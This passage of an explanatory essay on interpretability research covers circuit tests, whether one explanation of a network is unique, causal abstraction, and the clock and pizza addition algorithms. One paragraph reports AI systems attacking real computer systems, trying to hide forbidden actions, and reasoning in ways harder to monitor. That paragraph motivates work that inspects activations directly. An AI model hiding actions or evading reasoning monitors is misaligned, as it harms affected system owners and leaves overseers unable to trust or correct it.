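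*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post that defends the goal of full understanding, reports that the circuits are often simple enough to fully understand in a day. To test a circuit, the researchers set each part of the model outside it to that part's average over all of the training text. This test is harder to pass than one that uses averages over examples of the task. If every example contains an open quotation, a neuron that detects open quotations has a high average over those examples, so the circuit could rely on that neuron without including it.

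According to the post, the test is also weaker than some others, and neurons and connections chosen at random from the whole model are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. The method therefore comes close to completely explaining some behaviours, but not a whole model. The post describes a longer-term hope of producing an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 predecessor of GPT-2.

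### Whether this can work for large models

It is unclear what a complete explanation of a general language model would have to cover. In the addition task, one line defines the right answer and a computer can check all 12,769 inputs. GPT-2 has more than $10^{46}$ possible ten-token prompts, and no formula gives the right continuation of an arbitrary text. A compact proof requires some measure of success, such as a formula for the right answer.

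Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that people could understand such an explanation. In its strong form, it holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, as long as that knowledge falls within some class of complexity. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. The principle assumes that people have as much time as they need, along with memory aids and other tools. It would be false if models relied heavily on *alien concepts*, which people could not understand with any amount of translation or effort.

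Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability research needs at least the weak form to be true, but they offer no argument that it is. They leave the class of complexity undefined and invite others to make the principle precise and prove or refute it. They do suggest that, just as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, perhaps any mind above a certain threshold can understand any other in its class.

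The analogy doesn't go far enough, because simulating a system is different from understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could simulate GPT-2 by working through its multiplications, but this would only reproduce the trace. Supporting the principle would require showing that short, meaningful explanations exist, which computers' ability to imitate one another doesn't show.

The small networks provide some support. Few people would think to add whole numbers with cosines, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the method. The multiplication networks looked even stranger until somebody recognised that they were using logarithms. However, researchers chose these tasks partly because the mathematics was already well understood, so the results are weak evidence of what a model might learn from billions of pages of text.

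Lillicrap and Kording argued that even a model without alien concepts could store too many familiar facts for anyone to take in. AI systems that do interpretability research could help. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one small network, and wrote in 2023 that larger models would require automated methods. Cammarata, who thinks most neurons are readable as they are, now proposes using AI agents to test explanations in very large numbers of experiments.

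If agents described every neuron in a large model, the result would be more like a reference work than a theory. People could look up the parts relevant to a question, but they would have to trust descriptions that no person had checked. A computer can check a compact proof even if no one understands it, but so far the short proofs give weak guarantees even for a model that picks the largest of four numbers.

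Two leading research teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and other colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and describing models at other levels of abstraction.

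One reason Lindsey gives is that the written reasoning of AI models is becoming less useful for spotting problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers therefore have a greater need for methods that inspect activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

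These reasons are about what is urgent, and they don't imply that full decomposition is impossible.

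## Whether a trace supports only one explanation

More than one explanation can fit every number in a trace. How often this happens is easiest to find out in a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip to see whether the methods would lead to the explanation that engineers already had.

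### A chip with a known explanation

The chip was the processor of an early Atari games console and had 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). A simulation of it gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used the start of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

They first broke the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

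| Effect of breaking the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.) The 186 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so none of them is specific to Donkey Kong. If Donkey Kong were the only game that subtracted two numbers while starting up, breaking the part that subtracts would stop only Donkey Kong. The experiment would correctly show that the game needs this part, but very little about what the part does.

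Jonas and Kording also compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors followed brightness closely, as some neurons in the visual system do. They knew that the five they showed had no direct role in setting the brightness. The correlation probably arose because both brightness and the running code change between stages of a game.

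More data would not have helped, since they already had all of it and could change any transistor. They suggest that better hypotheses and more selective experiments would have helped. Someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one, and breaking transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can use both approaches. Nanda and colleagues, for example, looked for particular trigonometric formulas in a network that only did addition.

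Researchers can also check an explanation of the chip against its designer's plan. A trained network has no such plan, so they can decide between rival explanations only by testing the network itself.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Consider a tiny network for XOR, the operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two neurons:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 0.5), \qquad \text{output} = 3h_1 - 4h_2$$

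| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

XOR is true when OR ("at least one input is 1") is true and AND ("both inputs are 1") is false. We can read $h_1$ as representing OR, counting any value above 0 as true, and $h_2$ as representing AND, counting only 1.5 as true. We can also read $h_1$ as representing AND, counting only 2 as true, and $h_2$ as representing OR. Both readings fit the complete traces of all four possible inputs.

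Patching distinguishes the two readings of $h_1$. Suppose we run the network on 0 and 1 but give $h_1$ its value from the run on 1 and 1. The output is 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, which we can count as true because it is above 0.5. This is the result we should get if $h_1$ represents OR, since OR was already true before the swap. If $h_1$ represented AND, the swap would make AND true, and the output should become false. The OR reading also correctly predicts the result of every other swap of this kind.

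Swaps don't always leave a single winner. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and searched it exhaustively in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the circuits that still computed XOR on their own. Then they looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of each remaining neuron. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.
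- **Algorithm first.** They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate results. They tested each match with swaps. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 perfect matches between them.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first match, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity, but the problem remained. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

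These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different groups of neurons as two incompatible explanations, but a network can store one intermediate result in several places. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so a circuit can pass the test more easily than on a richer task. The finding that two different algorithms passed every swap in the same network is harder to dismiss. Larger models might not have this problem, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably want anyone who believes this to show why it would disappear.

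### A map that makes any algorithm fit

The algorithm-first search is an application of *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map connects the network's activations with the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable has the same effect in both. Researchers usually test this as follows:

1. They apply a reversible map $\phi$ to the activations of a layer, which gives them new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to a variable of the algorithm.
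2. They replace those coordinates with their values from a run on another input.
3. They reverse the map and let the network finish its computation.
4. They check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give if its variable had been replaced in the same way.

The fraction of matches is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A common choice for $\phi$ is a rotation trained to maximize this accuracy. A rotation can find a variable spread over many neurons if the variable corresponds to a set of directions.

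Nothing in the definition requires the map to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible map, a network is a perfect match for every algorithm that solves its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
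- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends largely on the second assumption. If every input leaves a unique vector, that vector identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then treat each vector as an entry in a lookup table and make each swap produce whatever output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

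They then tried to learn such maps in practice, using small language models and sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. When the map was a flexible neural network, the accuracy reached 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

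This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random network probably still preserves information about the names, and the map learns to do the rest. A perfect score can therefore reflect the map's abilities instead of the model's. But on a different task, which involved comparing vectors, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent with every map tested, including the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues think their map wasn't powerful enough.

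### Narrowing the choice

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, a rotation's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. This is some evidence for preferring rotations, but they can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated way. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards simple maps but admit that they can't formally justify the preference.

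Testing the map on new inputs is more convincing. A flexible map trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. An account of how a model tracks givers and receivers should work for any name, so this failure is a good reason to reject the map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the model's internal values at every step, which rules out algorithms that merely give the same answers. An algorithm's variable might be "the giver came first", while the model's activations are lists of numbers, so comparing them requires a translation. The translation still has to be simple, because an arbitrarily complicated one can make every step match.

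One could also prefer the shorter explanation and count the map as part of its length. A one-variable algorithm is very short on its own, but much longer if it needs a specially trained eight-layer network to connect it to the model. Length is a poor way to decide close cases, though. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a completely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

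Researchers can also accept several explanations as long as they help people predict and control the model. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions. This works well when the explanations always make the same predictions. But two explanations that have matched on every test so far may still make different predictions for an input nobody has tried, and then it matters which one is right.

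### The argument for one true explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe there is a single right explanation to aim for. They call it the *ur-explanation*, an idealised explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures the model has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this one.

Their argument adapts Putnam's *no miracles argument*, according to which the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it twice:

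1. Neural networks make accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle if their internal structures didn't correspond to anything real, so there are real structures inside them to discover.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, including what happens after interventions. This would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the truth, so it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

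They conclude that the ur-explanation is well defined and unique. Their argument gives some support to the claim that it is well defined, but hardly any to the claim that it is unique. They argue that a successful explanation is probably close to the truth, but two successful explanations could still describe the truth differently, as the list of animals and the list of attributes did in the earlier thought experiment.

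The no miracles argument relies on success at *new* predictions, which a flexible map lacks if it fails on unfamiliar names. The results on untrained models are therefore not the counterexample to the second step that they seem to be, even though the maps were very successful and there was no learned structure to find. The argument is stronger if researchers test their explanations on inputs that differ substantially from those they used to find them.

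Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on people's goals and on what they already understand. This view is compatible with a single underlying mechanism, but it means that the mechanism could have many good descriptions. The weights determine exactly what the network would compute for each input and after each intervention. The claim that they also determine one best way to divide the computation into concepts and steps still needs an argument.

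### The clock and the pizza

Some disagreements about mechanism do have clear answers. Nanda and colleagues' network added numbers by placing them on a circle and adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the *clock* algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They found that similar networks often use a different one, the *pizza* algorithm.

The pizza algorithm also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both give 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8. Since 2 and 8 are opposite, both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the network computes which line is closest to the midpoint.

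This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although on a clock the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. The networks in the study added two numbers and took the remainder after division by 59. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. The networks reduce the resulting errors by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

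For one circle with frequency $w$, the two algorithms give an answer $c$ these logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.87 for 1 and 3 on the clock face, 0.5 for 6 and 10, and 0 for 5 and 11. It doesn't depend on $c$, so it scales all the logits equally on any single run. A reader with only the logits from one circle on one run couldn't tell the algorithms apart, but comparing runs with different values of $a - b$ reveals the difference.

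Zhong and colleagues made this comparison for two networks, one with ordinary attention and one that had to give every position the same attention. When they isolated individual circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. They also measured how the logits in each network respond to small changes in the vector for each input number. The pizza algorithm averages the two vectors, so a change to either should have the same effect. The average cosine similarity between the responses was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention, which fits the pizza algorithm, and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention, which fits the clock algorithm.

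The design of the network largely explains the difference. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, and attention can help do this. The pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute one exactly, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock.

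Internal measurements can therefore reveal how a network adds, even when its correct answers don't. Some networks may combine the two methods, and many didn't arrange the numbers in circles. The distinction also depends on the level of detail, because both formulas contain the same cosine of $a + b - c$, and someone who ignores the extra factor could reasonably describe them as two versions of one algorithm.

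### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute concerned networks that learn to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call a system of this kind a *group*. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the one that results from combining them.

According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the matrices using its ReLU neurons, and converts the product back into a rearrangement. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up and concluded instead that the network works with *cosets*, which are sets such as "all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place".

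Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that neither earlier account had described. The network learns a small set of vectors, and multiplying them by a matrix from the first account rearranges them. With three objects instead of five, the vectors could point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Multiplying by one of the matrices turns the triangle by 120 degrees, which moves corner 1 to corner 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. All the turns and reflections that move corner 1 to corner 2 form a coset. Matrices and cosets are therefore closely related ways of describing the same operations, and each earlier account was partly right.

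To check whether their own account was better, Wu and colleagues turned it into a compact proof of the network's accuracy. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. It calculates how far the right answer's logit is ahead of the others there, and how much the real network's logits could differ. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. A false explanation weakens the guarantee but doesn't invalidate it.

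For rearrangements of five objects, the program ran three times faster than testing every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get any useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new account captures more of what these networks do, although there might be a better way to turn the old accounts into proofs. The evidence is also incomplete, since the program didn't guarantee that accuracy for the remaining networks. Because the guarantee concerns only a network's outputs, another explanation could lead to an equally short and strong proof.
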